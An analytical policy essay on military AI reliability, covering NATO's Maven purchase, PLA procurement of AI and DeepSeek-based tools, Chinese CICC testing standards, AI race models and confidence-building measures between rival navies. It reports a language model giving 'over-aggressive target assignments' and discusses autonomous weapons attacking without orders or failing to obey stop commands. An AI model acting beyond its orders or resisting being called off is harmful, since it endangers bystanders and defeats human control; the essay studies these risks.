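NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for its military operations. NATO described the purchase as one of the fastest in its history, taking six months from setting out the requirement to acquiring the system. NATO owns few weapons, so Maven, which helps commanders find targets, is one of the most important AI systems its principles directly apply to.

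NATO had committed to assessing Maven's risks before deploying it and may have done so, but it has apparently not published an assessment, a test result or an account of any change its principles led it to make. Buying Maven in six months shows that NATO can acquire AI quickly, but not whether anyone used that time to test the software in conditions such as poor data or jamming.

NATO's principles led to a review board and a pilot toolkit, but NATO has not publicly named a system that it delayed, changed or rejected because of them. Individual members may do better, but their national checks, such as Britain's annual statements, do not cover the alliance's shared software.

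Errors in Maven become more serious when several countries share it. If NATO's version contained an outdated entry like the one for the school in Minab, officers from different countries could see the same wrong label and take one another's agreement as confirmation. A member that kept its own list of schools and hospitals could catch the mistake if it had time to check Maven's entry against that list before the strike.

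## Does the Chinese military build and test AI as its writers urge?

Chinese military writers want AI that engineers have tested thoroughly and that people can control. The PLA seems to act on the call for testing at least some of the time, since it pays for tools to test AI, and defense-industry institutes have helped write reliability standards. There is much less evidence that the PLA requires operators to be able to stop a weapon. Apparently no public document shows how any PLA AI weapon performed in its tests.

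Most of the evidence comes from purchasing documents, which do not show whether the products worked or reached troops.

### What the PLA asks suppliers for

Probasco and colleagues used keyword searches and a language model to select about 9,000 AI-related requests from a larger set of PLA documents. The model also translated the requests, and the researchers read a large subset and checked the Chinese originals. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later papers. Since the collection also contains no requests for major weapons, it provides little evidence about the machines most likely to engage a target without orders.

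The PLA wanted software to predict political unrest, track ships and submarines, see through camouflage and help missiles tell targets from background clutter. One system would control more than 80 aircraft at once, at distances of over 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues do not report whether the aircraft would be armed or how many people would supervise them. If one operator spent a minute checking a target for each aircraft, checking them all would take more than 80 minutes.

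Some requests set performance targets. One specified cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million, and another specified battlefield communications with "high reliability". To show with 95% confidence that a camera meets its target, a supplier would need about 30 million trials without an error. The supplier could run the camera's software on that many stored images but could not fly a drone on 30 million missions, so a buyer can set strict pass marks much more easily for a camera than for a weapon.

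Probasco and colleagues mention no request that required AI to explain its recommendations or a person to approve a target. This is only weak evidence that the PLA doesn't care about either, because the researchers were cataloging capabilities, not safety clauses, and the PLA may give bidders detailed requirements privately. It may also have general rules that cover every purchase, just as Directive 3000.09 applies to an American weapon whether or not the contract mentions it. A few requests did imply a human user, such as one for displays of network traffic so that operators could spot anomalies.

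The short deadlines in many requests leave little time for testing in different seasons. That matters less for a prototype than for a finished weapon. A quick trial can even help a buyer reject a bad idea early, as long as the prototype doesn't go straight into use.

### DeepSeek in military purchasing

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes AI models that anyone can download and adapt. In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported that the PLA had sought tools based on these models in dozens of procurement notices over the previous six months. Reuters found DeepSeek in a dozen tenders but could not verify all the notices that the Jamestown Foundation had seen. Both numbers are tiny compared with the roughly 25,000 notices that the PLA's purchasing platform posts every day.

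*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 analysis by McFaul and Bresnick, describes one PLA request for a DeepSeek-based command system for an "unmanned [vehicle] cluster". In August 2025, another unit requested a DeepSeek system to translate, draft documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models, though they acknowledge that public documents cannot support comprehensive claims about adoption. The request for the command system shows that a PLA buyer was willing to consider a general-purpose language model for coordinating uncrewed vehicles, but not that such a system exists.

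More recent evidence has the same limit. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee published a joint investigation of Chinese AI models in November 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that the investigators found a January 2026 PLA request for servers that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models in a command system. The investigators identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

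Chinese researchers have openly reported the models' faults. According to the Jamestown Foundation, defense institutes that evaluated the models found that response times fluctuated and that results were hard to reproduce when networks were under stress. The test samples were also too small for much statistical confidence. One model, V3, sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, including "over-aggressive target assignments". In the desert, that might mean telling drones to attack vehicles that nobody had properly identified.

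These evaluations are probably the best public evidence of Chinese researchers finding dangerous behavior in AI that the PLA wants to use, but the accounts of them are secondhand and one detail looks wrong. Experts at a PLA artillery academy reportedly thought DeepSeek's V3 model would suit small vehicles better than its R1 model because V3 was more compact, but DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the two full models are the same size.

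DeepSeek's supporters in the defense industry also set conditions. They wanted military-grade verification to confirm its claimed advantages, and oversight to preserve human authority. The public record does not show whether any buyer wrote those conditions into a contract.

Other researchers have accepted much weaker evidence. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes ChatBIT, which researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences adapted from an American model. They argued that it was ready to answer military questions, analyze situations and support operations, partly because it beat a similar model on two language benchmarks, BLEU and ROUGE. These benchmarks mostly count the words and short phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference answer were "Attack the tank, not the tractor", the answer "Attack the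 tractor, not the tank" could score well because it contains the same words, even though it names the wrong target.

### Contracts for testing tools

Contract awards are better evidence than requests because they show that the PLA chose a supplier. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. Contracts won by state-owned companies were larger, averaging about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for the companies that reported no state ownership.

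Several of the contracts were for testing AI or checking its performance:

- Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract for a "verification environment" and a tool to analyze uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, a technique in which software learns by trial and error.
- Tsinghua University won one for software that generates adversarial virtual targets for drones.
- Northwestern Polytechnical University received almost $700,000 to design and verify an algorithm.
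- Rainbow UAV Technology, which makes military drones, won a contract to develop measures for verifying the performance of sensors on its Rainbow-4.

These projects fit the journal writers' worries about unfamiliar conditions and inputs designed to fool AI. McFaul and colleagues think the Beijing Jiaotong project would probably help assess robustness and Tsinghua's might help stress-test drone targeting. But they are working mainly from the projects' titles, and software that generates virtual targets could also be used for ordinary training. They do not count how many of the 2,857 awards concerned testing, so these four examples cannot show whether testing is a priority.

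The Rainbow-4 contract also raises a question about independence, because the drone's maker was helping to decide how to measure equipment on it. Engineers who know the aircraft may be the best people to develop a test, and American contractors also test their own products. The lack of independence matters more if nobody outside the company repeats the test, and the award notice does not show whether anyone will.

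### Reliability standards from the defense industry

The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a professional society, has published some of the most detailed Chinese rules for testing AI, but they are voluntary "group standards". The military has its own standards, many of them secret, and none of the PLA requests described in these studies is known to require compliance with CICC's.

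CICC's *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems* (2025) took effect on 12 September 2025. Its drafters include Beihang University, a software testing center for the ordnance industry, and institutes of state shipbuilding and electronics groups. The standard is not only for weapons. Its drafters also include an airline maintenance company and Britain's University of Warwick, and one of its measures is the cost of downtime in yuan.

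CICC defines reliability as the ability to keep performance within an acceptable range despite changes in the data, adversarial interference or failed components. In NSPM-11's terms, much of this is robustness. The standard requires test data to cover extreme conditions and combinations of interference, such as fog and jamming together. It also lists tests for sensor deception and for "adversarial patches", such as a misleading pattern on a truck.

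Under CICC's standard, a model must report its confidence, and developers must check that this confidence matches how often the model is right. They must also decide in advance how to handle predictions with low confidence. The US Defense Innovation Board wanted similar self-monitoring in 2019. If the desert drone reached snow and its confidence fell, it could refer the decision to a person, run an automatic check or take a cautious option. The automatic check is enough to comply with the standard, even if no person is involved. The general requirements also let developers choose the thresholds, as the American principles do.

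CICC's *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025), issued on 29 September 2025, explains how to test groups of drones, ground vehicles and boats:

1. Testers simulate the whole system on a computer, including rare and extreme situations.
2. They connect real controllers and communications equipment to the simulation and introduce delays, lost data and broken sensors.
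3. They run the real vehicles outdoors on tasks such as a joint search, surrounding a moving target or operating under jamming.

The system must pass a review after each stage before it moves to the next. The tests must include radio delays of up to two seconds, the loss of satellite navigation and the failure of some drones. They must also cover at least clear daytime, rain at dusk and fog at night, but need not cover snow.

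The standard's scores for finding targets count how many real targets the system detects and identifies. They leave out false alarms, which matter for engagements that no one ordered. Suppose a test field contains ten tanks and ten tractors, and the drones mark all 20 as tanks. They score 100% for detection because they found every tank. They also score 100% for identification, unless the testers counted the tractors as targets, in which case they score 50%. The standard does count false alarms for threat warnings and fault detection.

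The procedure also has no score for whether an operator can stop an attack. In the closest test, the ground station orders certain vehicles to leave the network or go to sleep, but the testers then measure how well the remaining vehicles reconnect, not how quickly the others obeyed. A navy could use the procedure to show that its patrol boats keep working after some are lost, and still not know whether it could call them off.

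CICC added standards for functional safety and testability in November 2025. The society has published AI standards faster than NATO, which has not announced the certification standard it began in 2023, but drafting a voluntary standard is easier than persuading 32 governments to accept one. CICC's speed is also not evidence that Chinese weapons makers use its standards.

### Failed trials, corruption and secrecy

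There is no publicly known case in which the PLA delayed, changed or canceled an AI weapon because it failed a test. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade showed that the PLA had the hardware, but it did not show that the software could find a target or stop when ordered.

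A few research papers report results from simulations. Cheung describes one in which engineers at a state aircraft company used a language model to help plan radar jamming, and the program's scores improved by about 25% to 31%. The researchers tested one technique under conditions they chose, so the result is weak evidence of how a deployed jammer would perform.

Corruption gives outsiders another reason to doubt the quality of Chinese equipment. In July 2023 the PLA department that buys weapons asked for reports of wrongdoing in procurement going back to October 2017. Li Shangfu ran the department for most of that period and then became defense minister. The Communist Party expelled him in 2024 over bribery. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that American intelligence had found missiles filled with water instead of fuel and silos with lids that did not work properly. The intelligence is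 secret, and none of these examples involved AI.

Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that won one of the PLA's biggest contracts for DeepSeek tools, was banned from military procurement for one year for submitting false documents in a bid. The ban shows that the PLA sometimes checks and punishes its suppliers, and that a major supplier was willing to cheat, but it does not establish that the company's products were faulty. Bribery can also corrupt testing if, for example, an inspector passes a drone that was never flown in fog.

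In the United States, auditors, legislators and journalists reported many of the problems with weapons testing. The PLA faces no equivalent independent scrutiny. China's legislature does not publish critical investigations of weapons, the PLA's auditors answer to the Central Military Commission, and PLA Daily prints only what the military authorizes. The lack of reported failures is therefore weak evidence that the weapons work. Combat has not exposed faults either, because China has not fought a major war since 1979.

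### Do buyers share the writers' concerns?

The caution in Chinese journals and newspapers could reflect a real demand within the PLA for better AI. Alternatively, it could be commentary that the people who buy weapons ignore. The two readings predict different evidence:

| Evidence | If buyers share the concern | If buyers ignore it | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on testing | The PLA pays for test tools | Contracts cover new capabilities only | Some contracts for test tools; unknown share |
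| Terms of ordinary purchases | Pass marks, stress tests and operator controls | Functions, prices and deadlines | Some performance targets; no reported requirement for human approval |
| Standards | Military buyers require them | They remain advice | Detailed voluntary standards; no known requirement to use them |
| Critical evaluations | Buyers delay or restrict faulty models | Purchases continue unchanged | Published criticism of DeepSeek; no known effect on purchases |
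| Failed tests | Some projects stop | Projects go ahead | No public record |

The contracts for testing tools suggest that buyers pay at least some attention to the concern. The timing is also consistent with buyers sharing it. The articles that Bresnick studied appeared between 2020 and 2022, the contracts followed in 2023 and 2024, and CICC's standards came out in 2025. But the military would probably have bought more testing tools as it bought more AI, whatever the journals published. The articles' authors may also have had an interest in the outcome, because an engineer who warns that testing is inadequate may hope for a contract to improve it.

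Some caution would make sense even if the PLA cared only about winning. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, found that the PLA wants generative AI to make intelligence work more accurate as well as faster and cheaper. A commander has reason to want software that finds tanks in fog and keeps working under jamming. The contracts and standards mostly serve this kind of reliability, which helps a weapon work when ordered.

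There is much less evidence on whether the Chinese military builds and tests AI to prevent attacks that nobody ordered. The purchasing requests that researchers have described do not cover what CICC's tests leave out. Party leaders may want tight control over weapons for political reasons, but outsiders cannot see that preference in the purchasing documents. Lim suggests that the PLA may no longer be able to keep PLA Daily's promise that AI will not replace commanders.

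Chinese analysts continue to warn about the risks of military AI while the PLA continues to buy it. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) describes analysts who fear that biased or insufficient data could lead AI to misjudge a nuclear crisis. More such articles would add little evidence that PLA buyers heed the warnings. A PLA contract for an armed drone would be much stronger evidence if it limited false alarms or required that operators be able to call off an attack.

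## Is reliability a shared interest between rival states?

The United States and China both spend money on making their military AI work. Neither has shown outsiders that it does enough to stop AI weapons from attacking without orders. When people call reliability a shared interest, they may be making any of three claims:

- Each state wants its own systems to be reliable.
- Each state gains if its rival's systems are reliable.
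- Both states would gain from an agreement that made their systems more reliable.

A state can want its own systems to be reliable without wanting the same for its rival's. Even if each state gains when the other's weapons are reliable, an agreement may not help, because both states may already be doing everything worthwhile to make their weapons reliable, or because the agreement may force them to reveal too much.

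### What a state wants from its rival's weapons

Rivals can share an interest in preventing unordered engagements while each hopes that the other's weapons fail in battle.

Nuclear weapons are a partial exception. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, worked on emerging capabilities at the Defense Department from 2022 to 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he argues that nuclear-armed states are less likely to automate in dangerous ways if they are confident they could retaliate after an attack. States that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, may find automation more tempting. A rival may therefore be less dangerous if it trusts its retaliatory weapons to work.

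The shared interest in preventing unordered engagements also depends on both governments wanting to avoid war. A government looking for a pretext for war might welcome an accidental attack by its rival.

### A 30-day crisis

Suppose two navies each keep 100 armed, uncrewed patrol boats in a disputed sea for 30 days, and each boat has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of an unordered engagement. Over the combined 6,000 boat-days, the chance of no unordered engagement is 0.9999^6000, or about 55%, so the chance of at least one is about 45%.

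| Daily chance per boat, one navy | Daily chance per boat, other navy | Chance of at least one unordered engagement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 45% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 28% |
| Zero | 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 6% |

Even if one navy's boats never attacked without orders, there would still be a 26% chance that the other navy's boats would. Once a navy has cut its own rate of unordered attacks tenfold, it would gain almost nothing from further work on its own boats, but a great deal from similar work by its rival.

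The calculation assumes that faults occur independently. If fog or a bad update affected many boats at once, the same average number of attacks would come in fewer but larger incidents. One boat's mistake could also trigger responses from the others, as in the "flash crash" that worried the Defense Innovation Board.

It would also be hard to prove that a navy had cut its rate of unordered engagements. To show with 95% confidence that each boat's daily chance of one was below 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 boat-days without any. With 100 boats, that would take more than eight years.

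### When would an agreement help?

Suppose an unordered engagement by either side would do each navy 100 units of harm. If one navy cuts its rate of unordered engagements tenfold, the risk falls from 45% to 28%, and that navy's expected harm falls by 17 units. If the other navy has already cut its rate, the same work reduces the risk from 28% to 6% and the expected harm by 22 units. If both navies cut their rates, the expected harm to each falls by 39 units.

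The work also costs something in money, delay or fighting ability. Whether an agreement would help depends on how much:

| Cost of the cut to each navy | What a navy does without an agreement | What an agreement could add |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 17 | Cuts its rate whatever the other does | Nothing |
| 17 to 22 | Cuts its rate only if it expects the other to | Confidence that the other will |
| 22 to 39 | Does not cut its rate, even if the other does | A gain for both, though each is tempted to cheat |
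| More than 39 | Does not cut its rate | Nothing, because the work costs more than it saves |

These invented numbers illustrate why the size of the cost matters. If the cost is 20, each navy mainly needs reassurance, so talks and openness about testing might be enough. If it is 30, each navy would do better by letting the other do the work, so an agreement would need some way to detect or punish cheating.

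### What the race models say

Formal models of technology races mostly study situations in which each side is tempted to cut corners. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled teams competing to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1.
2. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
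3. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
4. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s*, so the expected gain is ε*es*/μ. But each of the *n* teams already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the reduction only adds risk, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or keep full safety if that figure is above 1.

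With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk, as does doubling μ, which makes skill matter more than cutting corners. Having five teams instead of two raises the risk from 50% to 80%. With two teams, the risk rises from 50% to about 67% if they know their own capabilities, whether or not they also know each other's.

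Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the assumption that safety reduces performance but let luck affect the outcome. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. States usually take more risks in decisive races. Less decisive races are safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, because a state that learns it is far behind may stop competing.

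Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. Each side then invests less in safety, because it bears the full burden of its own caution while the resulting safety also depends on the other side. This model fits the patrol boats better than a race with one winner, since both fleets are at sea during the crisis.

In some models, rivals can show restraint without an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI companies choosing how fast to develop their technology. When the companies are equally advanced, both pause if their capabilities are not too far above a safety threshold, and race if they are well above it.

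*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a behavioral experiment in which participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to what their opponent had done before. The experiment shows how people react when unsafe development helps them catch up, but not whether it helps a military catch up.

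### Does safety make weapons slower or better?

The pessimistic results depend on safety putting a competitor at a disadvantage. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), an AI arms race is a prisoner's dilemma if work on alignment slows the growth of capability, and both sides then end up with too little safety. If safety made a system more capable, competition could encourage it.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) modeled companies that build products on another company's language model, and found that competition generally led them to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. Unlike a customer, who can reward a company for a safer product, a foreign coast guard cannot reward a navy for boats that leave it alone.

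For weapons, the right assumption depends on the kind of reliability. Testing that helps a weapon work when ordered improves its performance. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Horowitz and Paul Scharre, argues that rigorous testing delays a system but makes it more effective, so it has few disadvantages in peacetime. The delay matters more in wartime. Rushing can also waste money. During the Second World War, Germany diverted funds to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war.

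Preventing unordered engagements usually reduces performance somewhat, as when a military sets stricter target thresholds or programs boats to hold their fire when jammed. Some changes, such as better recognition of neutral ships, improve both kinds of reliability, but many safeguards do not.

The trade-off in the race models therefore applies mainly to preventing unordered engagements, which is the kind of reliability that rivals would like each other to have. Each military has its own reasons to make its weapons work when ordered. But when it prevents unordered engagements, it bears the burden while its rival gets much of the benefit.

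Militaries still have selfish reasons to prevent engagements that no one ordered, because a weapon that attacks by mistake may hit their own side. In 2003, false confidence in the Patriot air defense system's ability to tell friend from foe led to deadly friendly fire. But a military will probably work harder to protect its own aircraft than a rival's patrol ships, so an agreement could help most with errors that endanger only the rival or a neutral country.

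The race models also do not predict the greatest danger for technologies like patrol boats. Emery-Xu and colleagues think states are unlikely to cut many corners on safety for a new fighter jet or tank, because losing that race is only slightly worse than winning it. Military AI could be closer to the dangerous case if leaders believe it will decide the next war, and that belief may matter as much as the technology's actual capabilities.

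### American nuclear locks

The closest precedent for helping a rival make its weapons safer comes from nuclear weapons. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone without the right code from using a nuclear weapon. Because it prevents unauthorized use without making the explosion larger, the United States had good reason to want its rivals to have such locks too.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has studied when the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology and when it refused. In the early 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union know about their new locks, partly hoping it would build its own. American and Russian experts also exchanged nuclear security techniques from 1994 to 2005.

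The United States was less willing to help China. It exchanged some nuclear security techniques with Chinese experts from 1994 to 1999, but the Clinton administration refused a Chinese request for help with locks because it feared revealing too much about American weapon designs. After 2001, the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training for guarding its weapons, but not the locks. Pakistani officials worried that American technology might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

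Enmity alone does not explain this record, since the United States told the Soviet Union about its locks at the height of the Cold War. Ding emphasizes the complexity of the technology. A rival could copy the basic idea of an early lock from a description, but more complex systems depend on practical knowledge that experts can pass on only by working closely together. Such cooperation requires trust and may reveal how the weapon works.

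Much of AI safety resembles the complex systems. The part of the desert drone's software that keeps it from attacking tractors may be the same part that finds tanks, so an engineer could hardly share the safeguard without sharing the ability to find targets. Testing practices are easier to share. A government could recommend that every armed boat be tested with its radio link cut, and it would not have to reveal any of its own software. Horowitz thinks the easiest form of cooperation would be a modern equivalent of the nuclear locks, which would improve safety without improving capability, but says it is still unclear how this could work technically.

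Rival states could also trade knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (2022) models a deal in which a state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leading state shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can sometimes enforce itself, because each side would lose something by breaking it. A deal on autonomous weapons would be harder to arrange, because the leading state would need to know that its rival was not secretly developing the software it had given up.

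### Measures short of a treaty

Confidence-building measures are steps that rivals take to make accidental war less likely without necessarily limiting their weapons. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous maneuvers and harassment between their ships and set up regular consultations.

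Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that such measures could help to manage the risks of military AI. The CNAS paper then examined a range of options, which it presented as ideas for further study and not as firm recommendations. They include:

| Measure | How it might help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders publicly stress testing | Rivals feel less pressure to rush | A government may say one thing and do another |
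| Governments describe their test procedures | Others learn how to test well | Rivals' weapons may also become more effective |
| States promote common test standards | Countries have a shared reference point | Nobody can enforce or verify them |
| Civilian scientists work together on AI safety | Cooperation becomes easier | The results may help rivals' weapons |
| States agree on rules for encounters between autonomous systems | Each side knows what to expect | A state may break the rules if it gains by doing so |
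| Autonomous craft carry special markings | Others know what they are facing | Markings can mislead or confuse |
| Some areas are off limits to autonomous craft | Fewer encounters go wrong | States disagree about who owns the most dangerous areas |

An autonomous incidents agreement would set rules for encounters. For the patrol boats, it might require a minimum distance from crewed ships or a recognized signal for turning back. The other navy could see whether a boat kept its distance without inspecting its software, so this kind of agreement avoids part of the verification problem.

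The CNAS paper also suggests that a country could announce on its own that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired upon. If every navy did the same and its ships followed the rule, none would fire first. But the rule depends on the ships' sensors. A ship that mistook a signal flare for gunfire might fire first while its software recorded that it had followed the rule.

Past agreements suggest that an AI agreement would have modest results. Horowitz thinks the 1972 agreement slightly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. The United States and China made agreements on military encounters at sea in 1998 and 2014, yet dangerous encounters continued. Before the First World War, international rules restricted how warships could attack merchant ships. Submarines could not follow these rules without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, so navies abandoned them. An AI agreement could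 fail for the same reason if following it made boats easy to destroy.

In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. This suggests some interest in China, but one officer's article does not establish PLA policy. Horowitz expects an incidents agreement to work best in peacetime, so the two navies would need to negotiate it before a crisis began.

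### Helping an enemy's weapons work

The CNAS paper acknowledges that exchanging test methods poses a serious problem because better testing could make an enemy's weapons more effective. A government would have to decide whether a rival's weapons endanger it more when they are reliable or when they are prone to accidents.

The answer depends partly on what the two sides exchange. They could leave out tests of how well a weapon finds and hits its targets, and concentrate on questions such as these:

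- How quickly does a boat obey an order to stop?
- Does it hold its fire after losing its radio link, if its rules require that?
- How often does it mistake neutral ships for targets?

CICC's test procedure has no measure for whether a boat obeys a stop order. Sharing such a measure would probably not help a boat hit an enemy ship. Better recognition of neutral ships is harder to separate from better targeting. A rival could also learn from the results of lost-link tests how the boats behave when jammed, so the sides might share the test method but keep the results secret.

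The United States and China have already published a good deal about testing, including the Defense Department's manual on AI-enabled systems and the CICC standards. A discussion limited to general procedures would therefore tell a rival little it could not already read. It might also do little to improve safety, because the most useful lessons often come from detailed accounts of failures, which militaries most want to keep secret.

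### Confidence and wider use

If commanders trust a weapon more, they may use more of it or send it on riskier missions. Economists call this "risk compensation", as when drivers with better brakes drive faster. In the 2022 paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe apply the idea to rival states and find that risk compensation can offset or even reverse the benefits of making a technology safer.

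In the crisis example, both navies cut their rates tenfold, and the chance of an unordered engagement falls from 45% to 6%. If each navy then deploys 300 boats because of their good record, the chance rises to 16%. With 1,000 boats on each side, it returns to 45%. Safer boats would therefore reduce the risk as long as each fleet grew less than tenfold and the boats' missions stayed the same.

False confidence would be worse than wider use based on good evidence. Horowitz describes an early period in which people trust a new technology more than its performance justifies, followed by one in which they trust it too little. During the early period, operators may rely on a machine's judgment when their own is better. An exchange of test methods could help if it taught commanders their weapons' limits, but if it mainly produced reassuring statements, they might come to trust untested weapons more.

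### The uses of ambiguity

A government may also want a rival to be unsure what the government's weapons will do. A captain who thinks an autonomous boat might open fire by itself may keep farther away. The government could also blame a deliberate attack on a software fault. Some nuclear-armed states may want a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy kills their leaders. The CNAS paper notes that such a system could make these states less likely to launch on an uncertain warning, because they would be sure of retaliating later.

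Pursuing these benefits can backfire. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet Union hoped that the United States would decline to compete, but the United States believed it was behind and built missiles faster. By 1961, when the United States learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Similarly, a navy that hints its boats are unpredictable could lead its rival to deploy more boats or shoot first.

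Greater reliability makes a real accident harder to explain. Suppose one navy has a 2% chance of deliberately attacking first during the 30-day crisis, and its boats have a 26% chance of attacking without orders. An attack would then be deliberate only about one time in 14. If better testing cuts the chance of an unordered attack to 3%, an attack would be deliberate about two times in five. The other side would be far less likely to be attacked, but would have more reason to treat any attack as an act of war. As weapons become more reliable, rivals therefore have more need for a hotline and trustworthy records that can show when an attack was a mistake.
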